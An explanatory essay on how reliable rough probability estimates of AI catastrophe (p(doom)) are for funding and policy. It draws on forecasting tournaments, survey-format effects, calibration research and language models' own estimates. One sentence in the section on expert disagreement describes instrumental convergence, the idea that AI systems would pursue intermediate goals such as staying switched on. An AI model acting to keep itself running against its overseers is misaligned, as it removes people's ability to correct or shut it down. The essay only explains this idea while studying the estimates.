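# The reliability of back-of-envelope probability estimates in AI strategy arguments

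## What a back-of-envelope probability estimate is and how AI strategy uses it

A back-of-envelope estimate is a quick calculation from a few rough inputs, usually meant to be within about a factor of ten (an order of magnitude) of the truth. Physicists call it a Fermi estimate, after Enrico Fermi, who was known for getting good answers from almost no data. AI strategy concerns which dangers from artificial intelligence deserve attention and which projects or laws deserve money and effort. People who argue about it use these estimates for a harder kind of quantity, the probability of something that has never happened. A typical claim is that AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that even a small cut in that chance is worth a great deal of money. People disagree about whether such a number can support a decision, partly because they mean different things by "reliable."

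The classic example of the method comes from Trinity, the first nuclear test, in New Mexico on July 16, 1945. Fermi stood about ten miles away. When the blast wave arrived, some 40 seconds after the explosion, he dropped small pieces of paper from about six feet, and the moving air carried them about two and a half meters. From this he estimated that the bomb had released as much energy as 10,000 tons of TNT, or 10 kilotons. Norman, Thomas and Guillaumon (2026), in *Reinvestigation of the Yield of the Trinity Device*, give the established yield as 21 kilotons, so Fermi's estimate was low by a factor of about two.

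Fermi left no account of how he got from meters to kilotons. *Fermi at Trinity* (Katz, 2021) reconstructs a likely route. The distance the paper moved and the thickness of the pressure pulse give the speed of the air, and hence the energy in the blast wave at that range, about 1.5 kilotons. A formula that physicists at Los Alamos already had implied that roughly 15% of the bomb's energy would still be in the wave by then, which gives a total of 10 kilotons. A computer calculation from the same period put the remaining share nearer 1.6%. With that figure, the same scraps of paper would have given an answer of about 90 kilotons. Small errors matter little in a calculation like this, but a tenfold error in one factor makes the answer wrong by a factor of ten.

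### From a quantity to a probability

Other people could check Fermi's estimate. Norman and colleagues recount that Herbert Anderson of the Manhattan Project drove a lead-lined tank into the debris field, collected samples of the fused sand and got 18.4 kilotons from radiochemical measurements. Nobody can measure whether a 10% chance of AI catastrophe is correct. Whether or not the catastrophe happens, the outcome alone won't show that 10% was too high or too low. Such a figure is a credence, a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability.

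Credences can still be better or worse. The usual test is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. About one in ten of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster calls 10% likely will occur. The test needs many forecasts with known outcomes, but human extinction can happen at most once, and if it did, nobody would be left to score the forecasts. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) repeat the caveat that because "points won't matter if everybody dies", users of the forecasting site Metaculus can safely predict survival.

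For ordinary risks, people start from a base rate, which is how often such events have happened in the past. An insurer pricing fire cover has a long record of fires to count. For an AI catastrophe, Growiec and Prettner find no precedents and no close analogies. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, considers extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far, as an analyst might with terrorism deaths, but there are too few to fit a good trend. A trend fitted anyway would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but it would describe current technology, not the future systems that people worry about. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, add that no standard method exists for producing such a probability. Each estimate reflects the views of the person making it on how fast AI will develop, how hard it will be to make safe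 and how well institutions will respond.

Researchers call this condition deep uncertainty, when people do not know or cannot agree on the right model or the probabilities of its inputs. Growiec and Prettner cite 2025 work by Field that found two camps among AI experts. Those who see AI as a tool that people can control tend to give low probabilities of disaster, while those who see it as an agent that people cannot control tend to give high ones. More data on a single input will not settle a disagreement about what kind of thing AI is.

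The best-known number of this kind is p(doom), someone's credence that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Scribner (2026) notes in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some speakers mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. Many also leave out a time limit. So two people who both say 10% may disagree, and someone who says 5% may be more worried than someone who says 20% if the 5% covers only extinction in the next ten years. Published figures range from under 0.01% to over 99%. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton recently gave 10–20%, and in the same month told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

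### The form of the strategic argument

A credence by itself recommends nothing. To get a recommendation, people multiply it by other quantities, and the usual form is:

*value per dollar = chance of the outcome × share of that chance an action removes × stakes ÷ cost*

The product of the first three terms is an expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Here it is the value of avoiding the catastrophe multiplied by the small probability that this action prevents it. The stakes can be measured in lives, in money or more broadly by how well the future goes.

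Public debate often considers only the first term, the probability of catastrophe. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a scientist at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that the chance of AI killing all humans was above 10% "within the next decade". He was supporting Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned with a similar warning. As Reuters reported in *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026), members of Congress from both parties responded with calls for action, and one asked for a special session on AI. A figure above 10% is a good reason to look for a remedy, but choosing between laws also requires estimates of how much each would lower the risk and what drawbacks it would have.

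The economists Growiec and Prettner ask how much a benevolent planner, acting for all humanity, would pay to reduce p(doom). They decline to predict p(doom) itself, but conclude that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies substantial spending on AI safety. Their argument depends on the stakes being so large that a wide range of probabilities leads to the same advice.

Grantmakers have to fill in every term, because they must choose between projects. The clearest published example comes from outside AI. Coefficient Giving's *How We Use Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations in Our Grantmaking* (2025) sets out a grant for a trial of atorvastatin, a cheap cholesterol drug, as an addition to standard tuberculosis treatment:

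- Staff projected 5.5 million patients who might benefit, and guessed that 60% would take the drug if it worked, which leaves 3.3 million.
- About 6% of treated patients die. A tenth fewer deaths would be a reduction of 0.6 percentage points, or roughly 19,900 lives a year.
- At 27 years of healthy life per death, and $100,000 of assigned value per year, the benefit comes to $54 billion. The grant would bring that benefit forward by one year.
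- Staff put the chance of success at 40% and the full cost, including later trials, at $7 million. The return is therefore about 3,000 times the cost, against a minimum of slightly over 2,000.

More than a year later, the staff thought they should have used a 30% chance of success, a speed-up of three years and a much longer wait before most patients got the drug. The first change cuts the estimated return by a quarter and the second triples it. The longer wait lowers it, since fewer people should have tuberculosis by then, but the corrected return is still higher than the original. These are large revisions for a calculation whose main inputs, the number of patients and their death rate, come from records. Coefficient Giving does not base its decisions on the calculation alone. Its staff also weigh things that are hard to model, such as a grantee's leadership and track record, as *Guide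 to Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations for Global Health and Wellbeing* (Hickman, 2025) advises them to do.

Estimates about AI use the same kind of arithmetic, but with much less evidence behind the inputs. *my cost effectiveness unit*, a LessWrong post by someone who advises donors, works through several. One concerns a $50 million political fund for AI safety. If the fund gets 0.1% of the way to a US government that handles AI safety well forever, and such a government would cut the chance of an AI takeover by 30 percentage points, the fund removes 0.03 percentage points of risk. The adviser acknowledges that some inputs in these examples are placeholders, and thinks that most people who try this will reach conclusions "driven more by their errors than by true differences between opportunities", but still finds the method useful for people with practice.

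### A worked funding estimate

An illustrative case with round inputs makes the arithmetic easy to follow. None of the first four numbers is a measurement.

| Quantity | Illustrative value |
|---|---|
| Chance that AI kills everyone | 5% |
| Share of that chance the project removes | 0.01% |
| Lives at stake | 8 billion |
| Cost of the project | $10 million |
| Expected lives saved | 40,000 |
| Cost per expected life saved | $250 |
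| Benchmark: cost per life saved by a top charity | $5,000 |

Multiplying 0.05 by 0.0001 gives 0.000005, or one chance in 200,000 that the project prevents the catastrophe. Dividing 8 billion lives by 200,000 gives 40,000 lives, and dividing $10 million by 40,000 gives $250 per life.

The benchmark has much stronger support. GiveWell (2021), a charity evaluator that updates its figures yearly, puts the cost of saving a life through its top charities at $3,500 to $5,500, averaged over grants from 2022 to 2024. Giving What We Can's *We should’ve done it in 1955* gives $5,000 as the average for two malaria charities. Compared with that figure, the AI project looks 20 times as good.

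A malaria program that spends $10 million at $5,000 a life should save about 2,000 people across many villages, and the evaluator can later check whether the nets arrived. The AI project, by contrast, will almost certainly save nobody and has a minute chance of saving everybody, so its 40,000 is an average of those two results and will never be the actual number saved. The estimate also counts only people alive now, and anyone who adds future generations can make the cost per life as small as they like.

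Misread wording can distort an estimate as much as a bad guess. The project removes 0.01% *of the risk*, which lowers it from 5% to 4.9995%. Someone with the same beliefs about AI who reads this as 0.01 percentage points, a drop from 5% to 4.99%, gets 800,000 expected lives saved at a cost of $12.50 each, which is 20 times as many lives as the correct reading gives.

The $250 is in the range that funders have discussed. *my cost effectiveness unit* quotes a standard that Linch Zhang proposed in November 2021 and labelled "very fragile thoughts". The standard was about $100 million for each 0.01 percentage points of existential risk removed, and perhaps $300 million for urgent grants. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive, that is $125 to $375 per expected life saved.

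### Three meanings of "reliable"

A critic who calls the $250 estimate unreliable might mean that it lacks agreement, accuracy or robustness. An estimate has agreement if other people and other methods would give similar numbers. Estimates are accurate if they match what happens, and calibration is the test of this for probabilities. An estimate is robust if the decision would stay the same even if the inputs were wrong by as much as they are likely to be. An estimate can have any one of these qualities without the others.

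Estimates of the Trinity nuclear test's yield show how consistency, accuracy and usefulness can vary separately. In the 1990s two teams applied the same method to fused sand from the site. One got 13 kilotons and the other an average of 40, with a fourfold spread between its samples. Norman and colleagues point out that both teams had assumed a debris field about ten times too large and a rate of radioactive cesium production about nine times too high, two errors that nearly cancel. So the same method can give very different results, and wrong inputs can still produce almost the same answer as correct ones. Any of these estimates would also have supported the decision to declare the test a success. Katz judges that even Fermi's 10 kilotons, at most half the true yield, was enough for that.

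Agreement between estimates is weak evidence of accuracy when people copy one another, and people can also reach similar estimates from very different views. Growiec and Prettner calculate p(doom) from four probabilities: that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives, that it takes over key decisions, that its goals conflict with human flourishing, and, if they do not conflict at first, that they go wrong later and nobody can correct them. Setting all four to 50% gives a p(doom) of 19%, and setting them to 100%, 30%, 30% and 50% gives 20%. Two people with those views would report nearly the same number, but one would be certain that such AI is coming while the other would give it a 50% chance, and they would probably fund different work.

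Even accurate estimates can lead to a bad choice. If one charity saves a life for $4,000 and another for $4,500, estimates within 20% of the true costs can still rank them in the wrong order. GiveWell calls its estimates "extremely rough" and says that nobody should take them literally. It uses them mainly to find large differences, and relies heavily on other evidence when two programs have similar estimates.

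Much of the disagreement about using p(doom) in policy is between people who want different things from the number. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that governments must prioritize among speculative dangers, but argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that these probabilities make speculation look more quantitative than it is. Their objection is mainly about accuracy. A product manager at Metaculus also focuses on accuracy, replying in *a case for nuanced risk assessment* that explicit probabilities let everyone track who predicts AI progress well. Growiec and Prettner rely on robustness instead, so they can accept that every published p(doom) is a guess.

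Robustness is the easiest of the three to test, because the test takes only arithmetic. In the worked funding estimate, a person who puts the risk at 1% gets $1,250 per expected life, and a person who puts it at 20% gets $62.50. Both should prefer the AI project to the $5,000 benchmark. At a risk of 0.1%, the project costs $12,500 per expected life, which is worse than the benchmark. The two are equal at 0.25%, a twentieth of the stated 5%. But the share of the risk that the project removes is also a guess, and probably a worse one. If the true risk and the true share are each a fifth of the stated figures, the cost per expected life is $6,250, and the malaria charity was the better choice.

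## How people arrive at a first number

A figure like the 5% in the worked funding estimate usually starts as someone's answer to a question in a survey, an interview or a conversation. The person answering has no record of past extinctions to consult, so the scale, the wording and any numbers they have just seen can have a large effect on the answer. In one survey of college graduates, asking the question differently changed the median estimate of extinction risk by a factor of 750,000.

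### Scales, anchors and round numbers

Even experts have trouble estimating probabilities in their own field. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes how researchers asked specialists in esophageal cancer to mark several probabilities on a horizontal line labeled 0, 0.5 and 1. The specialists were uncomfortable with the line, which gave them very little to go by, and they seem to have spaced their marks partly for looks. The researchers also asked them to picture 100 patients with certain characteristics and say how many would show a particular sign. Cancer specialists can draw on real patients they have seen, but someone estimating the chance of human extinction has no comparable experience.

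People also avoid the ends of a scale. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* cites experiments going back to the 1970s in which people overestimated rare events and underestimated very likely ones. Careless errors may be part of the reason. If the right answer is 0.1%, a person can be too high by almost 100 percentage points but too low by only a tenth of a point, so these errors raise the average estimate. Guessing two points too high matters little when the right answer is 50%, but when it is 0.1%, the resulting estimate of 2.1% is 21 times the right answer.

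An anchor is a number that pulls later estimates toward itself, even when it is irrelevant. In the best-known demonstration, published by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

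Published estimates of AI risk can work as anchors too. The philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) lists existential risks over the next century and puts the risk from AI at 10%. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, says in an interview that many people cite Ord's figures, although they are one person's forecasts across several fields (Rodriguez and Harris, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, 2024). Karger also recounts a *New York Times* podcast in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was optimistic about AI and, when pressed for a number, put the chance of extinction at perhaps 15%. Using 15% in the worked funding estimate would cut the cost of saving a life from $250 to $83, even though 15 looks low on a scale from 0 to 100.

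Most people answer in round numbers. This does modest harm in the middle of the scale, though Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, found that rounding 888,328 geopolitical forecasts into coarse categories made them less accurate. Near zero, rounding can determine which option looks better. In the worked funding estimate, the AI project matches the malaria charity at a risk of 0.25%. Someone who thinks only in whole percentages has to choose between 0%, which makes the AI project worthless, and 1%, which makes it four times as good as the charity.

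Someone who answers 50% may mean "I don't know" rather than intend a probability. In 1999 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin studied why open-ended survey questions attract so many answers of exactly 50. They concluded that many respondents had the phrase "fifty-fifty" in mind and meant that they had no idea. Showing people an explicit scale from 0 to 100% reduced the excess of 50s. Growiec and Prettner's method turns four answers of 50% into a p(doom) of 19%. If those answers meant "I don't know", the 19% is no more informative than they were, even though it looks like a considered view.

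### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The most thorough attempt to collect these probabilities is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 169 people took part. About half were experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats, climate change or existential risk in general. The rest were superforecasters, people with a top record in earlier tournaments on questions that had answers within a year or two, such as who would win a foreign election or what gold would cost.

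The organizers spent about six months on definitions, because earlier surveys had used "AI risk" for anything from annoyance to extinction. They asked separately about extinction and about catastrophe, meaning the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. The forecasting then had four stages:

1. Each participant gave private estimates.
2. Superforecasters discussed the questions in teams with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts, and everyone could revise.
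3. The organizers merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts argued with each other.
4. Each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise again.

By the end, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, down from 0.5% in the first, private stage. The median AI expert gave 3%, down from 6%. The experts' median was therefore still about eight times the superforecasters', compared with twelve times at the start. Karger puts little weight on the change, partly because AI news during those months may have affected answers and partly because many experts left. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude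 that neither side materially moved the other in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments.

The XPT's organizers could pay people for accuracy on short-range questions, but a bonus paid in 2100 would not motivate anyone. For the long-range questions, they therefore asked each participant for an unpaid estimate of their own and a prediction of what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and they paid for predictions that came close. Karger describes a separate experiment with 1,500 members of the public that suggests why this might help. On short-range questions, people paid for matching superforecasters did about as well as people paid for being right, and both groups did better than people with no incentive. The XPT's headline medians come from the unpaid estimates. Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers also tended to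 give lower risks, though that skill is only indirect evidence about extinction.

The 3% and the 0.38% also don't describe experts and forecasters in general. About 500 people applied after the organizers wrote to universities, companies, think tanks and their own contacts, and Karger calls the result a convenience sample, made up of people willing to spend four months on the project. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. That movement tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has long taken extinction from AI seriously. One participant in the online discussion suspects that people who join such a project are more open to strange ideas than most, which might raise the experts' estimates further. This is plausible, but checking it would require personality tests of the participants.

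### Percentages and "1 in X"

A survey that the institute ran alongside the tournament raises a more basic doubt about all these percentages. The institute first put the extinction questions to 912 college graduates recruited through an online platform. Their median estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2100 were 5% from any cause and 2% from AI. Both answers were between those of the superforecasters, who gave 1% for extinction from any cause, and those of the experts, who gave 6%. Karger's first thought was that the organizers could have skipped the tournament and asked random people on the internet.

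The researchers then surveyed people from the same sample again, but first showed them ten events with their probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They asked respondents to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median answer was 1 in 15 million for human extinction by 2100 and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI.

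Putting each median for AI extinction into the worked funding estimate, with everything else unchanged, shows how much is at stake:

| Who answered, and how | Median chance of AI extinction by 2100 | Cost per expected life saved |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts, percentage | 3% | $417 |
| College graduates, percentage | 2% | $625 |
| Superforecasters, percentage | 0.38% | about $3,300 |
| College graduates, "1 in X" after examples | 1 in 30 million | $375 million |

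The AI project beats the $5,000 benchmark with any of the three percentages. It is 75,000 times worse than the benchmark with the last answer, although the respondents had learned nothing new about AI.

The experiment changed both the format of the answer and the examples that came before it, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Commenters on the institute's announcement disagree. One expects the format to matter even with few examples, because people associate "1 in X" with lotteries and percentages with elections, where the numbers are rarely tiny. Another suspects the list of rare events was responsible, and suggests two surveys to separate the effects. One would show the same rare events as percentages, so that death by lightning becomes 0.0003%, and the other would keep "1 in X" but use more common events, such as dying in a car accident (1 in 100).

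The institute has tried part of this by repeating the question without the rarest examples. Several respondents picked the lowest probability left on the list. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that these people may have been badly calibrated, or may just have been trying to say that the risk is very low. The medians fit the second reading fairly well. When respondents answered in percentages, their median for AI was 40% of their median for all causes, and in the "1 in X" version it was half. The ratio hardly changed, although both medians fell by almost six orders of magnitude. Respondents seem to have had a rough sense of how AI compared with other dangers and to have taken the absolute level from the question.

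The low figures are not necessarily accurate. Superforecasters and experts in the XPT agreed on about 0.004%, or 1 in 25,000, for extinction by 2100 from natural causes such as asteroid impacts, where a long physical record gives some idea of the base rate. The chance of extinction from any cause cannot be smaller than the chance from natural causes alone, so if the tournament's figure is even roughly right, the survey's 1 in 15 million is about 600 times too low. The tournament's figure was given as a percentage and so may be too high, but it would have to be at least 600 times too high for the survey's to be right.

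Examples can also improve an answer. During the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that a person in the United States dies of a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than one in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning is about 1 in 300,000, Rodriguez reasoned that stings probably kill more people and raised the guess to 1 in 70,000. The right answer is around 1 in 50,000. The example helped because Rodriguez knew enough about both ways of dying to judge which was more common. Most people don't know enough about AI extinction to judge whether it is more or less likely than a death by lightning.

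As of September 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute had not repeated the experiment with experts or superforecasters. An employee, commenting in a personal capacity on the institute's announcement, admitted that the size of the effect had surprised the staff, but expected it to be smaller in the tournament itself. Most of the experts had already formed views on these risks, so the question was less likely to shape their answers, and superforecasters are used to converting between percentages and odds.

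That is probably right, but it doesn't settle how much smaller the effect would be. Another commenter replied that if the switch lowered superforecasters' estimates by three orders of magnitude and experts' by four, everything the employee wrote would be true and the risk estimates would still change massively. A much smaller effect would change the worked funding estimate. The superforecasters' 0.38% has to fall by only about a third to reach the break-even point of 0.25%, while the experts' 3% has to fall by a factor of twelve. Prior views offer limited protection against the effect, since people in this field have mostly discussed p(doom) in percentages, and an expert who settled on 5% years ago may have done so partly because of the scale.

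Researchers can test ways of asking about rare events on questions with known answers, such as deaths by lightning, and then use the best method to ask about extinction. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* lists this among the Forecasting Research Institute's aims for future tournaments. Karger said in 2024 that a large experiment under Pavel Atanasov was finding that some ways of asking gave more accurate answers than others. The experiment then had forecasts from only a few hundred people, and Karger did not know whether the result would hold up. The institute's later review of the XPT still listed methods for improving low-probability forecasts as future work.

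Research on public communication offers advice that can help people check their own estimates. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) suggests giving a probability in more than one format, and using frequencies such as "4 in 1,000" where a percentage would need decimals. It also recommends keeping the denominator the same across comparisons, because some readers think a 1 in 700 chance is a bigger risk than 1 in 500, since 700 is the larger number. A person who says 2% can test how firmly they hold that estimate by asking whether "1 in 50" or "20 in 1,000" feels equally right.

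### How far apart the answers are

Medians and ordinary charts hide how much individuals disagree. Half the superforecasters in the XPT gave 0.38% or less for AI extinction by 2100, so their answers bunch together at the bottom of a scale from 0 to 100%. A logarithmic scale, on which each step is a factor of ten, shows that some of those answers differ by many orders of magnitude. Of the 29 AI experts, two gave far lower figures than the rest, whose answers are spread fairly evenly on the logarithmic scale from about 1 in 1,000 to near certainty. The experts' answers for extinction by 2030 covered around ten orders of magnitude.

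Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, analyzed 163 of the tournament's forecasts of extinction risk from AI, made by superforecasters and experts. Grilo uses risk per year. Converted to risk over the whole period to 2100, the 5th percentile is about 1 in a million and the 95th is about 37%. The lowest nonzero forecast was about 1 in 100 billion and the highest was about 92%. Seven forecasts, six of them from superforecasters, were exactly zero. Grilo excludes these from the percentiles as nonsensical, since nobody can be infinitely confident that humanity will survive, and supposes that they stood for some astronomically low number.

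In the worked funding estimate, moving from the 95th percentile to the 5th raises the cost per expected life from $34 to about $13 million. The lowest probabilities in that range probably exaggerate the disagreement. As the survey of college graduates suggests, someone who writes 1 in a million and someone who writes 1 in 100 billion may both mean that it won't happen, and both would fund the malaria charity. The disagreement between 0.1% and 30% is harder to dismiss, because it is large enough to change the decision and both sides have probably thought about their numbers.

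The institute later brought together 22 people from both sides of that divide. The worried group put the risk from AI by 2100 at about 25% and the skeptical group at 0.1%. Each participant spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject, and Karger believes they came to understand one another's arguments. They also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but the best one they found was expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

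The two groups were closer on a different question, which covered the next 1,000 years and a wider set of outcomes that included AI causing the loss of half the world's population along with a large drop in well-being. The worried group gave 40% and the skeptics 30%. Both groups also thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant areas by 2100. Much of their apparent 250-fold disagreement about whether AI is dangerous was therefore about when it would cause harm.

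AI researchers also disagree among themselves. In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, 1,321 of them gave a probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. The median was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. Someone reporting "what AI researchers think" can accurately quote either figure, although one is about three times the other. The question set no time limit and included disempowerment, so the 5% doesn't measure the same thing as the XPT experts' 3%.

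Part of the spread in estimates may come from what people have read. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asks why one computer scientist, Roman Yampolskiy, puts the chance of catastrophe at 99% while another, Yann LeCun, puts it at effectively zero. Field emailed 1,090 people with a background in machine learning, and 111 responded. Of those, 63% had at most heard the name of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas. Field concludes that communication about AI safety should start by explaining the basic concepts. But the survey would show the same pattern if people read about the subject because they were already worried, in which case more reading would not move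 the skeptics much.

### Why 241 language models agree on 10%

Language models' estimates agree far more closely than people's do. In November 2026 Kauk put the AI researchers' question, word for word, to 241 models from 33 developers. The prompt asked for a probability between 0 and 1, a 90% confidence interval, the most likely cause and a short explanation. Kauk ran every query five times and averaged the results. The median estimate was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The researchers' answers had varied five times as much.

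The 241 answers averaged 10.2%, with a standard deviation across models of 4.6 percentage points. Treating them as independent judgments gives a margin of error of about 0.6 points, but that margin measures how consistently models produce a certain answer, not how close the answer is to the actual risk. Developers train their models on overlapping collections of text, which may well include this survey question, the published results and many people's p(doom) figures. They then train the models further in how to respond to users, often in similar ways. An error that is common in the text can therefore appear in all 241 answers, and averaging would not remove it.

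Kauk draws the same conclusion and offers some evidence for it. In 18% of the explanations, the models cited surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and others may have drawn on them without mentioning it. Giving a model more time to reason barely changed its estimate, though it raised the upper end of the range. Estimates from models released since March 2026 are no higher than those from older models but are closer together, possibly because the newer models share more of their training material.

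More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. This pattern is harder to explain as an average of what people have written. Kauk raises the possibility that more capable models have some information about their own abilities and that this informs their estimates, but notes that the data do not show it. Price is only a rough proxy for capability, and the more capable models might just reproduce expert opinion more accurately. Training a model on text without the published estimates would be one way to find out.

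The study also used a single prompt in English and asked for a probability between 0 and 1. Given the college graduates' answers, it would be worth testing whether the same models still give 10% when the question asks for "1 in X" and starts with lightning strikes. A person who has settled on 10% and asks a chatbot for a second opinion will probably get roughly the same number back, but until someone does that test, the agreement is no reason to be more confident in it.

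## How optimistic and pessimistic bounds are chosen

People who doubt a single number often put a range around it. Someone who puts the risk of AI killing everyone at 5% may add that it could be as low as 1% or as high as 20%. This sounds more careful than 5% alone, but readers can use the range only if they know what its ends stand for. People use "bound" for at least four things, and the same 1% could be any of them:

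| What the speaker means by "at least 1%" | What the speaker is claiming |
|---|---|
| A percentile, such as the 5th | There is one chance in 20 that the right figure is lower |
| The best case imaginable | No believable story gives a lower figure |
| A deliberately cautious value | The speaker's real estimate is higher, but erring low is safer here |
| A concession for the sake of argument | The conclusion holds even at 1%, whatever the speaker believes |

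An optimistic or pessimistic bound can be scored against outcomes only if it is stated as a percentile. If someone gives many 90% intervals, ranges that should contain the true value nine times in ten, about a tenth of them should miss. A bound meant as a best case depends on how much the speaker can imagine. A bound meant as a concession has to be one the other side would accept, and 1% would be too high for the median superforecaster in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, who gave a 0.38% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100.

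Whether a value is cautious depends on the decision. A donor comparing an AI project with malaria nets would be cautious to assume a low risk from AI, while a regulator deciding whether to allow a new AI system would be cautious to assume a high one. Caution can also affect figures meant as best estimates. *The Quality of Experts' Probabilities Obtained Through Formal Elicitation Techniques* (Winkler, Hora and Baca, 1992) describes a study that checked experts' estimates of average repair times at nuclear plants against the plants' records. Nine of the twelve estimates were too long, perhaps because the experts were being cautious.

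A range alone also doesn't show how likely the values within it are. Kenyeres points out in *Probabilistic or possibilistic expert knowledge modeling?* that an expert who gives two limits may think every value between them is equally likely, or may not have meant to say anything about their likelihood.

It is also unclear what a range around a probability is supposed to contain. Winkler, Hora and Baca argue that events such as a serious nuclear accident have no "true" probability, and they advise asking experts only about quantities that someone could observe, at least in theory. Taken strictly, this advice rules out an interval around p(doom). The interval can be read more loosely as covering the figures the speaker might settle on after seeing much better evidence. Below, the "true" risk from AI means the figure the speaker would settle on after seeing that evidence.

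### Why intervals are too narrow

In 1969 Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked graduate business students for ranges on almanac questions, which have answers that anyone can look up. The students' 50% intervals contained the answer only about 33% of the time. Alpert and Raiffa gave different groups different instructions for the outer limits, and Winkler and colleagues report how often the answer fell outside them:

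| Outer limits the students gave | Misses if well calibrated | Actual misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1st and 99th percentiles | 2% | 46% |
| 0.1th and 99.9th percentiles | 0.2% | 40% |
| Lowest and highest possible values | 0% | 47% |
| "Astonishingly" low and high values | about 0% | 38% |

Students who gave the lowest and highest values they thought possible missed the true value about as often as students who were trying to leave a 2% chance of missing it. So a range described as "worst case to best case" may be no wider than an ordinary confidence interval.

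In *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* (2004), Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman found that people's intervals missed too many answers mainly because they were too narrow for what people knew. On questions such as the year of the first hot-air balloon flight, intervals were sometimes only 40% as wide as they needed to be. Variation in width explained part of the problem, because even if intervals are about right on average, the narrow ones lose more answers than the wide ones gain.

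In *When 90% Confidence Intervals Are 50% Certain* (2005), Karl Halvor Teigen and Magne Jørgensen asked people how sure they were of intervals set at a 90% level. The answer could be 50% or less, and the intervals contained the true value even less often. The widths hardly changed when the instructions asked for more or less confidence, so people seem to have given a range that felt informative and accepted whatever percentage the experimenter attached to it. If people who estimate AI risk do the same, readers can learn very little from the "90%" in front of their range.

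Experts answering questions in their own field are often no better. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) collected 49 studies of 516 experts, on subjects from volcanoes to air traffic control. Each expert gave 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for quantities whose true values the researchers knew or would learn. The team tested whether the true values fell within each expert's ranges about as often as they should. Only 133 experts, or 26%, passed at the usual 5% threshold. Even careful measurements can have intervals that are too narrow. Among 27 published values for the speed of light from 1875 to 1958, the later accepted value fell outside the implied 98% interval 11% of the time.

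Some weather forecasters do much better. In two studies that Winkler and colleagues cite, forecasters' 75% intervals, which should miss 25% of the time, missed 27% and 21% of the time. Finding out the next day whether they were right probably helps, although another group of forecasters gave 98% intervals that missed 30% of the time instead of the expected 2%.

### What widens them

Feedback on earlier answers helps most, at least in some experiments. Alpert and Raiffa's students cut their misses from 34% to 19% after seeing how they had done on their first ten questions. Students in a 1973 experiment by Schaefer and Borcherding got more extensive feedback and cut theirs from 39% to 12% with one method and from 50% to 6% with another, against a target of 2%. But in a 1980 study by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, training only cut misses from 41% to 40%. Nobody can get feedback on extinction forecasts,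 but someone who gives ranges for AI risk could practice on questions about next year's AI systems and would at least learn how narrow their ranges usually are.

The wording of the question also affects how wide the bounds are. Soll and Klayman got wider intervals by asking for the low end and the high end separately, and Teigen and Jørgensen did so by asking for values that were *improbably* low or high. Another method is to name a value and ask how likely the quantity is to be below it. In a 1978 experiment by Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards, the usual request for percentiles produced ranges that missed the true value 34% of the time, against a target of 2%. In versions where the experimenters chose the values, the miss rate fell to 5%. Winkler and colleagues warn that those values may have served as anchors and improved the answers by accident.

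That method suits funding decisions because the decision determines which value to ask about. In the worked funding estimate, it is the break-even risk of 0.25%. Asking "How likely is it that the risk is below 0.25%?" is more useful than asking for the lowest plausible risk, and the person answering doesn't have to invent a bound.

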